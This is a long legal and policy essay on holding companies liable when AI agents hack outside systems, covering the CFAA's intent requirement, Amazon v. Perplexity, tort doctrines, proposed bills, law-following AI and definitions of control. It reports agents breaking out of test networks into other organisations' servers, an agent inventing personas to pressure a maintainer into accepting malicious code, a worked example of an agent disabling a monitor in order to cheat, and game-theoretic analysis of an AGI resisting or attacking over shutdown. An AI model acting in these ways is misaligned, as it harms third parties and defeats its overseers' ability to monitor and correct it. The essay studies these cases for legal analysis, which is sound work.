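Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* records that sponsors introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025, the same day as S. 2938. Both are Hawley's bills, but the AI LEAD Act treats an AI system as a thing like a toy car, while S. 2938 covers its "scheming behavior". The bills don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is about who pays and the second is about what to test for. But they suggest that legislators who want to talk about products find it hard to avoid talking about the products' behaviour, and even their motives.

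The worry that calling a system uncontrollable would excuse the company running it is also weaker than its supporters think. A driver who tells the police that his brakes don't work does not help his case if he knew that when he set off. Similarly, if a statute called a system uncontrollable and a company ran it anyway, the description would be evidence against the company. A legislature can decide whether the word excuses or incriminates by how it writes the rule.

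### The missing intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Justice Department policy, quoted in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

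A prosecutor could charge people, such as the staff at OpenAI, but not the agents that used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. None of the staff told the agents to break in or knew at the time that they had. If only people's actions and intentions count in law, the staff supervised a test badly, but no one committed hacking.

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. FBI director Kash Patel seems to agree. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), he suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would go after people who create models intending to commit a crime.

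Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, showed the same subcommittee how odd this is. Johnson reports that he suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout. Ohm told the senators that the result would read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. He is right about the OpenAI reports, but the substitution wouldn't always make the employee look like a criminal. In late July the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), points out that some of the prompts said the models were in a simulation, when a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. An employee whose boss had told him the target was simulated would have an honest defence. If the two incidents call for different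 treatment, someone has to look at what each system had been told, and looking only at the humans' state of mind would miss that.

Lawyers have tried two ways to find the missing intent without changing the statute. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance, because after a few, everyone in the industry knows what agents can do and the next break-in is at least a knowing one. This argument treats general knowledge of a risk as knowledge of a particular act. A brewery knows that some of its customers will drive home drunk, but it doesn't know that a particular man is doing so tonight. The Justice Department's policy is about awareness of the facts behind a particular access. General knowledge of what agents can do is strong evidence that a company was reckless or careless, but rather weak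 evidence that it intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

The other attempt relies on the text of the CFAA. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, argues that section 1030(a)(5)(B) already has a recklessness standard, which could cover a company that deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a network connection in place. But under that section, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access that causes the damage must be both intentional and unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI intended the access.

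The earliest famous case under the statute depended on the same distinction. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. He had not meant to disable them, but the courts convicted him because he had deliberately sent the program into computers he had no right to enter. They did not require any intent to cause the damage. OpenAI's position is better than his because it built a test environment meant to keep its agents out of other people's computers.

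Victims who lost at least $5,000 can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, but these claims depend on the same offences and so require the same intent. Congress also barred such claims over the negligent design of software.

### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on a question that sounds very close to this one. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can find and order products on Amazon when a user asks. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Techdirt reports that Perplexity got around Amazon's blocking by leaving out the line of text that would have identified the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute, and in March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case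 continues.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Ravia and Hammer's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (2026) explains that the judges thought Amazon would probably fail to prove "access", which both statutes require. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes their reasoning that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity.

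The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for moving around the site. It therefore relies on the user's direction and "cannot operate wholly independently", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit's ruling comes close to adopting the instrument view, in which a person does the accessing and the software is the tool. But it decides little about the July attack, because the judges were predicting who would win, and the case has gone back to the district court (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026), the judges noted the limits of their holding. An agent that runs for days without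 direction might well fall outside it.

Suppose a court extended the Ninth Circuit's ruling on who the user is to the events of July. Perplexity could point to a customer who had chosen to shop on Amazon, but OpenAI had no such customer because it both built and ran the agents. If the user is the one who accesses a site, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. OpenAI would reply that the Comet user at least chose the website, whereas nobody chose Hugging Face. Even if that reply failed, a plaintiff would have proved only access. The CFAA requires intentional access, and the ruling doesn't establish intent.

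The lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology may test some of this, since it relies on the same California statute that Amazon used. The Ninth Circuit's reading of a state law doesn't bind California's state courts.

### Liability without intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin agree that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They warn that if liability depends on intention, anyone who delegates a task to an AI program might gain immunity by doing so. They propose objective standards, which the law already uses in many places and which don't require proof of the program's intentions. A court asks whether conduct was reasonable, or treats the actor as having intended the likely result, and applies the standard to the people and companies that design and deploy the program.

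Negligence is the obvious objective standard. A plaintiff has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm. The evidence against OpenAI looks strong on both points, because the company went ahead with the July tests after the warnings of late May. Foreseeability gets easier to prove with every incident. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advice to companies that use agents, already assumes that an agent will eventually go rogue.

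Reasonable care is harder to define when AI agents work very fast. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A company might argue that it did all anyone could, but a court might answer that if nobody can watch 1,200 agents, reasonable care means running fewer. This is in effect a dispute about whether the agents can be controlled, and under the negligence standard a judge or jury settles it case by case.

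Product liability concerns the product's defects rather than the company's care. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, as Dickinson Wright note. American courts have long let bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty steering, sue over defective products. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, objects that Hugging Face never bought or used OpenAI's model, but under that rule it wouldn't have to. The larger obstacle is that product liability applies to those who sell or distribute products, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack. Most AI companies test their models before selling them, so product liability would tend not to cover break-ins that happen during testing, as these did.

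The same Mondaq commentary prefers strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the doctrine that makes a demolition firm pay for a neighbour's broken windows however carefully it set the charges. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts gives courts six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to others;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
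- the extent to which the activity is uncommon;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

These six are factors for a judge to weigh, and several are close, though the commentary calls them "elements of proof" and concludes that AI testing clearly meets them all. Testing agents for hacking skill is uncommon, and the number of incidents suggests a high risk of some harm. But the harm so far has been modest, and the tests are valuable because they are how people find out what a model can do. The factor about place suits explosives in a city better than software. A sealed test network is the appropriate place for such work, but the network used was not sealed.

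A case will most likely depend on whether reasonable care could have removed the risk. The best evidence that it couldn't comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The Mondaq commentary reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test sessions, in an environment where internet access was provided deliberately and nothing had malfunctioned. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online personas to press the maintainer to accept it. OpenAI's case suggests the opposite. If OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting on what its own staff saw in May, then ordinary care would have worked and negligence law can deal with it. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 1990 when it refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway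 tank car, because such leaks result from carelessness. So a plaintiff who proves that OpenAI was careless weakens the argument for strict liability, and a company that wants to avoid strict liability has to argue that it could have controlled its agents.

Strict liability under the Restatement also covers only harm to people, land and belongings, so it may not cover the cost of cleaning up servers and replacing stolen credentials. Many courts limit negligence claims by strangers in a similar way. A legislature could change these limits. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, and told senators that existing state tort law is flexible enough to do a good deal in the meantime.

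### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would deal with the intent gap. As MeriTalk summarises it, the AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

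The bill's important change is to what the operator has to know. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor must prove intentional access to somebody's computer. Under the bill, as summarized here, it would be enough that the operator knowingly ran the agent, and an operator running 1,200 agents would know it was doing so. The part on developers also fits the July facts. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny having reason to know that they might. The argument in court would be over whether the safeguards were reasonable.

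The word "recklessly" is a problem because the summary uses it to describe what the agent does. Criminal lawyers use it for someone who is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway, so a prosecutor would have to show something like awareness in a piece of software. That would put the category mistake at the centre of a bill whose chief sponsor insists that AI agents are products. Hawley himself attributes the recklessness to people. In a newspaper article that MeriTalk quotes, he wrote that his legislation would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", and corporations liable when they design agents recklessly.

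Whether "recklessly" describes the agent or its operator makes a large difference to small users. A dentist might buy an ordinary AI agent and knowingly run it to fill cancelled appointments, and the agent might break into a rival practice's booking system to find patients. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a prosecutor could charge the dentist without showing that she was aware of the risk, provided a court found some way to call software reckless. If it describes the operator, she is probably safe, but a company that had watched its agents reach the internet without permission in May and ran them again in July would not be.

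Public descriptions of the bill don't settle which reading is right. Hawley's article supports the reading in which the operator must be reckless, and so does the CFAA, where "recklessly causes damage" refers to a human defendant. The summary may have borrowed that wording and made an AI agent the subject. Congress could remove the doubt by making it an offence to run an agent "in reckless disregard of the risk" that it will break into other people's computers. A court could then apply the provision without deciding whether an agent can be reckless, although it would still need evidence of what the agent did and what its operator had seen it do before.

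## The view that the law can treat an AI system as an actor

The summary of the AI Agent Accountability Act, probably unintentionally, raises the question of whether an AI agent can be reckless. Some legal scholars would let courts answer this question. They believe a judge can find that an AI agent obeyed or broke a rule, and even that it meant to break it, without deciding whether it has a mind.

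Treating an AI system as an actor works well for describing what an agent did, and it fills part of the gap in intent that the July attack exposed. It works less well for enforcement, because nearly every sanction would still fall on people. It also does not settle what counts as one actor when hundreds of agents act together.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, starting with central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They call something a "legal actor" if the law treats its actions as its own and imposes duties on it. A legal actor need not have any rights, so it need not be a legal person. The law already accepts the reverse case, since a baby has rights but essentially no duties.

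Their reason is that an AI agent can read a law, work out whether a planned action would break it, and change the plan. They accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This argument does not require the knife to have feelings. To find that an agent broke a rule, a court needs to know that the rule applied, that the agent had enough information to recognise this, and that it went ahead when it could have acted differently. Prompts and activity logs are evidence of all three.

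A stronger argument concerns delegation. An employer has to pay for an employee's accident only if the employee committed a tort, for example by driving carelessly. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a court can't apply this rule to an AI agent's owner unless it can treat the agent's behaviour as wrongful. If software can't do wrong, a company that replaces its drivers with AI agents can be held liable in one fewer way for the same work.

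The proposal also helps explain what makes an instruction valid. A human agent has no duty to obey a principal's unlawful order, and O'Keefe and colleagues want the same rule for AI agents. If a landlord tells an AI agent to turn away tenants because of their race and it declines, it has not been uncooperative, because the instruction was not valid. However, putting the law first doesn't settle what an agent should do when its developer and its user give it lawful instructions that conflict.

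O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They are unsure which laws should bind such agents, and they would consider letting an agent take some legal risks. They think the case for binding agents by law is strongest in government, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. The idea has attracted interest but no consensus. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), more than forty scholars discussed it for three days in August 2025, and participants may disagree with many of the ideas in the proceedings.

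Duties without rights have few precedents. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) points to Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. Spain can, for example, tax a dead person's estate before any heir has accepted it. But unlike an AI agent, an estate has assets. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a much worse precedent in slavery, which imposed duties on people while denying them rights. They reject it as a model and leave open whether some AI systems might one day deserve legal protection.

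### Following a rule because it is a rule

An AI agent can comply with a rule in the thin sense for several reasons. Suppose the law bans sales calls before 8 a.m., and three companies have AI agents that never call before 9. The first company told its agent to keep office hours. The second company's agent weighs the profit from an early call against the likely fine. The third treats the ban as a limit on what it may do.

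The three agents' call logs look the same until the law or its enforcement changes. If the legislature moves the limit to 10 a.m., the office-hours agent keeps calling at 9, so it was never following the law. If the regulator then stops issuing fines, the calculating agent also goes back to 9, and only the law-following agent still waits until 10. An inspector could make both changes in a test and interpret the result without a theory of consciousness.

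O'Keefe and colleagues call the calculating kind of agent an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law when doing so is advantageous. They compare it to the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a different attitude, the "internal point of view", in which a person uses a rule as a standard to guide and judge conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues claim that developers can design an AI agent to behave as though it held Hart's attitude, though they don't claim that it can actually hold it. They also claim that nobody has to deploy an agent that behaves like the bad man.

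The difference between a henchman and a law-follower matters most when nobody is watching. A henchman that expects an inspection will pass it, so if a statute requires only that an agent act like a law-follower, and inspectors announce themselves, both kinds of agent will pass. But developers don't yet know how to make an agent follow the law reliably, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that agents will not follow the law by default.

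### What company law can lend

Courts convict companies of crimes that require intent, even though companies have no minds. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for illegal rebates to sugar shippers, treating the knowledge and purposes of the railroad's employees as the railroad's own. This method does not carry over to AI, because an AI agent contains no humans whose intent courts could attribute to it. Courts could look to the developer's staff instead, but the required intent would still be missing.

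Other ways of attributing knowledge or fault to a company carry over better to AI. A New Jersey court held in 1952 that a company has notice of what is in its own records. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which an AI agent "knows" any information someone gave it while it was working. Some lawyers also consider a company at fault if its culture encourages crime, or if it discovers an offence and doesn't correct the cause. The equivalent for AI might be a developer that saw a model cheating in training and kept rewarding the cheating.

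The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, one of Bryson's co-authors, would let jurors treat a company as a single agent and infer its most likely mental state from all the circumstances of its act. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow the same inference for AI. The evidence could include the AI agent's instructions, how its developer trained it, scientific studies of its inner workings, and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act.

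They also cite an objection by another legal scholar, Erin Sheley, that jurors' intuitions about mental states are unreliable for anything that isn't human. This seems more serious for AI than for companies, since most jurors have at least worked for a company. An AI system's chain of thought may not help jurors much, because it does not always reflect what produced the action. The UK Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, lists the mental element among the legal problems that AI raises. It also notes that even a model's developers have trouble knowing why it produces a particular output.

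As a fallback, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest dropping the mental element. A legislature could define an offence by the act alone, such as making a false statement to get someone's property, or it could ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. They would mark such an offence with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish it from the human crime. A rule like this would make SB 53's human-equivalent crime test easier to apply.

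### A definition of intent that needs no mind

Computer scientists have tried to define intent rather than rely on intuition. They look for functional intent, which an observer attributes to a system because it selects actions for their effects, without claiming anything about what the system experiences. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not promoted that outcome.

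Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make this exact. Let V(a) be the agent's expected utility from an action a. To calculate it, take each situation the agent considers possible, multiply the value the agent puts on the result by the probability it gives that situation, and add these up. Let V(b, X as under a) be its expected utility from doing something else, b, while a set of outcomes X still turns out exactly as a would have made it turn out. The agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing a if some set X that includes O meets both of these conditions:

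- V(a) ≤ V(b, X as under a) for at least one alternative b;
- V(a) > V(b, Y as under a) for every alternative b and every smaller set Y within X.

Under the upper condition, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a once X is certain to happen anyway. The lower condition excludes from X anything that made no difference to the choice.

The definition uses sets because people can act for two reasons at once. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he wants both dead, he would plant it even if Rufus were certain to die of something else, so under a simpler test applied to each death separately, he wouldn't count as intending to kill Rufus. He would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were already certain, so both belong in the set X.

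Suppose an AI agent restarts a jammed server. The restart clears the jam, but it also turns off a monitor, a program that records what the agent does and blocks forbidden actions. The monitor then stays off. Finishing its task adds 10 to the agent's utility, and the restart subtracts 1. The agent's only alternative is to leave the server alone.

Two different agents might give this command. The stalled agent can't finish its task until the jam clears. The jam makes no difference to the cheating agent, which can finish only by copying answers from a file that the monitor blocks. The table shows what each action is worth to each agent when the results are certain.

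| Course of action | Stalled agent | Cheating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 9 | 9 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it alone, with the monitor already off | 0 | 10 |
| Leave it alone, with the jam already cleared | 10 | 0 |

If the monitor is already off, the cheating agent prefers to leave the server alone, because 10 is more than 9, so it intended to affect the monitor. The stalled agent would still restart the server, because 9 is more than 0. For the stalled agent, a set containing both the monitor and the jam meets the upper condition but fails the lower one, because the jam alone is enough, so losing the monitor was a side effect.

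An investigator can't look up an agent's utilities, but she could rerun both agents with the monitor already off and see which still restarts the server. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a behavioural definition of intent. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is certain. The paper also refines Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account so that it picks out the particular result the agent wanted and excludes results it could not influence. The definition covers means as well as ends, so a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch the coffee intends to resist.

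Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call an emergency number and not to treat himself. In a version of the question where an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. It had therefore intended to get him an ambulance, according to the test, and that result seems right.

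Another trial shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated a French recipe for the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to the danger. An investigator therefore has to change the outcome without giving the agent other information that might affect its choice, which is hard with a system that responds to every word. Ward and colleagues prove that intent inferred from behaviour matches intent defined by the agent's beliefs and utilities, but only for an ideal agent that chooses best under every such change.

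The result can also depend on which alternatives a court considers. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both effects if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. Opposing lawyers would each choose the comparison that suited them unless a statute specified which one to use.

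A larger problem for lawmakers is that the definition doesn't count the stalled agent as intending to leave the monitor off, even if the server's manual had warned the agent that this would happen. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) points out that, under a narrow concept of intent, unacceptable outcomes can count as unintended side effects. Criminal lawyers address this with oblique intent, which covers a result that someone foresaw as almost certain but did not want. Ward and colleagues describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He doesn't directly intend to destroy the car, but few people would excuse him.

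In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) defines direct, oblique and ulterior intent for software. Ulterior intent is the aim of doing something further, as when a burglar enters a house to steal. Ashton accepts that an algorithm can't commit a crime while it has no legal personality, but he thinks its intent could still help a court decide whether its owner was complicit.

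A rule against disabling monitors should therefore use the word "knowingly" rather than "intentionally". The people who rely on a monitor lose it whether or not the agent's aim was to disable it, and a log can show whether the agent had read the warning.

### Cooperation as a bargain

Law-following AI depends on developers building the right kind of agent. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider what the law could do if developers fail and the result is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as humans that pursues long-term goals on its own. Such a system cooperates, in their sense, when it keeps the peace because peace serves its goals better than conflict does. This has little to do with obedience. A plumber who turns down a job may still be a peaceful neighbour, and an AI system that follows every order until it is strong enough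 to take over is not cooperating.

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would do better with a replacement that shares 80 per cent, so it has a reason to shut the system down or reprogram it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI has a reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have a reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace to war.

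They argue that threats of punishment would not help much, because the AI already expects to be shut down. They are also sceptical about giving it a right not to be shut down, because humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems became more capable, and because the right would help the AI only at humans' expense.

Their solution is to let AGIs make contracts, hold property and sue for torts, as companies can. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up, and would lose those gains if a war ended the trade.

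The table uses invented numbers, not Salib and Goldstein's, to show how this might change an AI's choice. Each cell gives the humans' payoff and then the AI's. Trade under enforceable contracts adds 5 to each side's payoff if both keep the peace.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 without contracts; 8, 8 with contracts | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

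Without contracts, the AI gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 by attacking peaceful humans, and 1 instead of 0 by attacking hostile ones, so it attacks in either case. With contracts, it gets 8 by staying at peace with peaceful humans and 4 by attacking them. But if it expects humans to attack, it still does better by attacking.

Contracts therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and the outcome depends on trust. If the AI thinks that humans will keep the peace with probability p, keeping the peace is worth 8p to it on average, and attacking is worth 4p + (1 − p). Keeping the peace is better whenever p is above 0.2, so a little trust is enough when trade adds 5 to each side's payoff. More generally, if trade adds g, p has to be above 1/g. If g is less than 1, no amount of trust is enough, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

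The argument depends on humans having something worth selling. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, since an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. They also admit that contract rights are not a complete solution and that a catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

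O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI systems duties without rights, while Salib and Goldstein think an AI system needs basic rights before it can have duties, because they don't expect the law to deter an AI that has nothing to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues' approach is more useful for a statute today, because an inspector can check whether an agent followed a rule but can't observe the payoffs that would show whether it was cooperating in the strategic sense.

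### A defendant with nothing to lose

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's worry about a defendant with no assets applies to any law that imposes duties on AI. Salib and Goldstein can reply that if an AI owned property, a court could take it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that punishment is only one way to get compliance, since a speed bump, for example, slows cars without a fine.

Supporters of this view point out that states already treat companies as actors. A state grants a charter only for lawful purposes, and its courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. Directors breach their own duties if they deliberately make the company break the law. Similarly, a government could require proof that an AI agent follows the law before anyone uses it in a tax office, for example.

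This is a good reply, but it puts the burden back on people, because the developer or the tax office has to supply the proof and faces the consequences if it is false. The agent's "duty" becomes the standard that inspectors apply to a product. That is enough to make "the agent broke the law" a meaningful description, although a victim who wants compensation must still sue a person or a company.

### Which thing is the actor?

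"The AI" could mean a model's weights, one running copy of the model, or a group of copies. The weights are a file that does nothing until somebody runs it, but they shape the behaviour of every copy. A running copy has its own instructions, tools and log. A group can do something that no member does alone, such as a break-in that its members divide into small steps.

The choice affects blame and remedy. Deleting one running copy achieves little if someone can start another from the same weights in seconds. Retraining the weights would change every later copy, including copies doing work that had never caused trouble. In July, retraining would also have treated the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack the same way as the roughly 500 that used the message board but stayed out of the attack.

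Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem among fishermen. Leaving aside the burden of acting differently, they measure an actor's blame for an outcome by how much another choice would have reduced its probability. If each fisherman rightly expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would hardly help, so his blame is low even though the fish stocks collapse. If the fishermen count as a single actor, their blame is close to 1, because together they could have prevented the collapse. The same measure would probably give similar results for the July agents, since the attack would very likely have continued if only one of the 700 had stopped. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave for further research how to divide a group's blame among its members.

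Knowledge raises the same difficulty. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. If one AI agent knew whose server it was entering and another knew that the group had no permission, the same rule would treat the group as knowing both facts. The rule may be fairer to a group of AI agents than to a bank, because message logs can show what each agent told the others.

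The unit should depend on the purpose, as it does in company law, which distinguishes an employee's act from a subsidiary's debt. A running copy is the natural unit for deciding what an agent knew and intended, and a group is the natural unit for an event that its members produced together. The weights and their safeguards are the natural unit for deciding whether anyone may keep using the model. But the statute has to specify which unit applies. If it set a penalty for each AI agent that broke into a computer, one court might count the July attack as one violation and another might count 700.

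### Whether personality would protect the makers

The Law Commission says that many of the legal problems with AI arise partly because AI has no legal personality. It calls granting AI some form of personality a "potentially radical option" and says that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify it. It makes no proposal but thinks the question may need discussion now because AI is developing so fast. Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personality for AI.

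Salib and Goldstein's proposal is open to Bryson and her co-authors' objection that a firm could give its riskiest work to an AI with few assets. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring such an AI to carry insurance, or by letting courts reach its maker's assets, as they sometimes reach the assets of a sham company's owners.

O'Keefe and colleagues avoid most of this because their agents would own nothing and would not be legal persons. They want developers and users to have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law, so an agent's violation would be evidence against its developers and users.

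Even so, their proposal might give those people a new defence. If the law treated an AI agent's actions as the agent's own rather than as the use of a tool, OpenAI could argue that the trip to Hugging Face was a frolic. California's Assembly Bill 316 should defeat that argument in civil cases there. A legislature elsewhere that imposed duties on AI agents would need a similar clause.

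## The view that controllability can be defined and measured

Many engineers and some lawyers think a legislature can define control without deciding whether an AI agent can have duties or intentions. On their view, control is a relation between people, a system and the setting in which it runs. To check whether a caretaker can stop a lift, an inspector asks him to press the emergency button and times how long the lift takes to stop. An inspector could likewise test whether people can stop an AI agent without knowing whether it wants to stop.

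This is probably the most promising approach for somebody drafting a statute. It offers no general formula, because the exact test engineers use for simple machines doesn't work on a large AI model. The definitions that do work leave some parameters for a legislature to set. Whether OpenAI was in control during the Hugging Face attack depends mainly on one of these, the time limit.

### Who has lost control

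Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguishes local control from general control. People lose local control when those legally responsible for operating and supervising an AI system can no longer control it. They lose general control when no human can. If a bank's trading program locks out the bank's staff but the stock exchange can still disconnect it, the bank has lost local control, but people still have general control.

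Nobody lost general control in July, because OpenAI could end the test runs. Whether OpenAI lost local control depends on whether a company "can" control agents that it doesn't know it needs to stop.

Scherer lists several ways people can lose control of an AI system: a malfunction, a security breach, flawed programming, and a computer that reacts faster than people do. None requires the system to want anything. He also argues that even a loss of general control need not endanger the public if the system's objectives match the public's, though he expects such a match to be hard to achieve. His terms specify who has lost control, but not what control consists of.

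### Control as a loop

Safety engineers have a fuller account, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats control as a loop. For example, a swimming pool attendant reads the chlorine level from a meter, compares it with the safe range for swimmers, and opens or closes a valve. The safe range is a "safety constraint", and the attendant has lost control when the chlorine level leaves that range. The cause may be a jammed valve, a faulty meter or an attendant who has fallen asleep.

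*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this account to AI. An analyst using the accompanying method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. She then maps who controls what, looks for commands that would be unsafe or missing, and works out how each failure could happen. A hazard can arise even if every part works as designed.

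In OpenAI's case, one constraint was presumably that test agents stay off the internet, and an agent broke it on 26 May. By this definition OpenAI lost control that day, whether or not it could have switched the agent off. An analyst could also locate a fault in the monitoring, since staff could end the runs once they tried, but no alert led them to do so until 19 July. Staff also had a false picture of what they were controlling, since the people who repaired the outage of 4 July didn't know about the agents' message board.

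The definition works only if the constraints are well chosen. If a developer counted every formatting rule as a safety constraint, the definition would be as broad as the one in S. 2938. STPA guards against this by tying each constraint to a loss that somebody wants to prevent. A more serious limit is that Barrett and colleagues worked with a simple control system and have not fully dealt with multiple AI agents or systems that have no single controller, and roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages are a much harder case than one pool.

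The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use a similar idea. In their 2023 draft specification for AI systems, control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch. The published version, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), has sections on levels of controllability and how to verify it, and its introduction states that the effectiveness of control can be tested. Handing over control should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity. A regulator who adopted the specification would still have to decide what is reasonable.

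Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control seldom define what they would be losing. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. On their account, staying in control requires four things:

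- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
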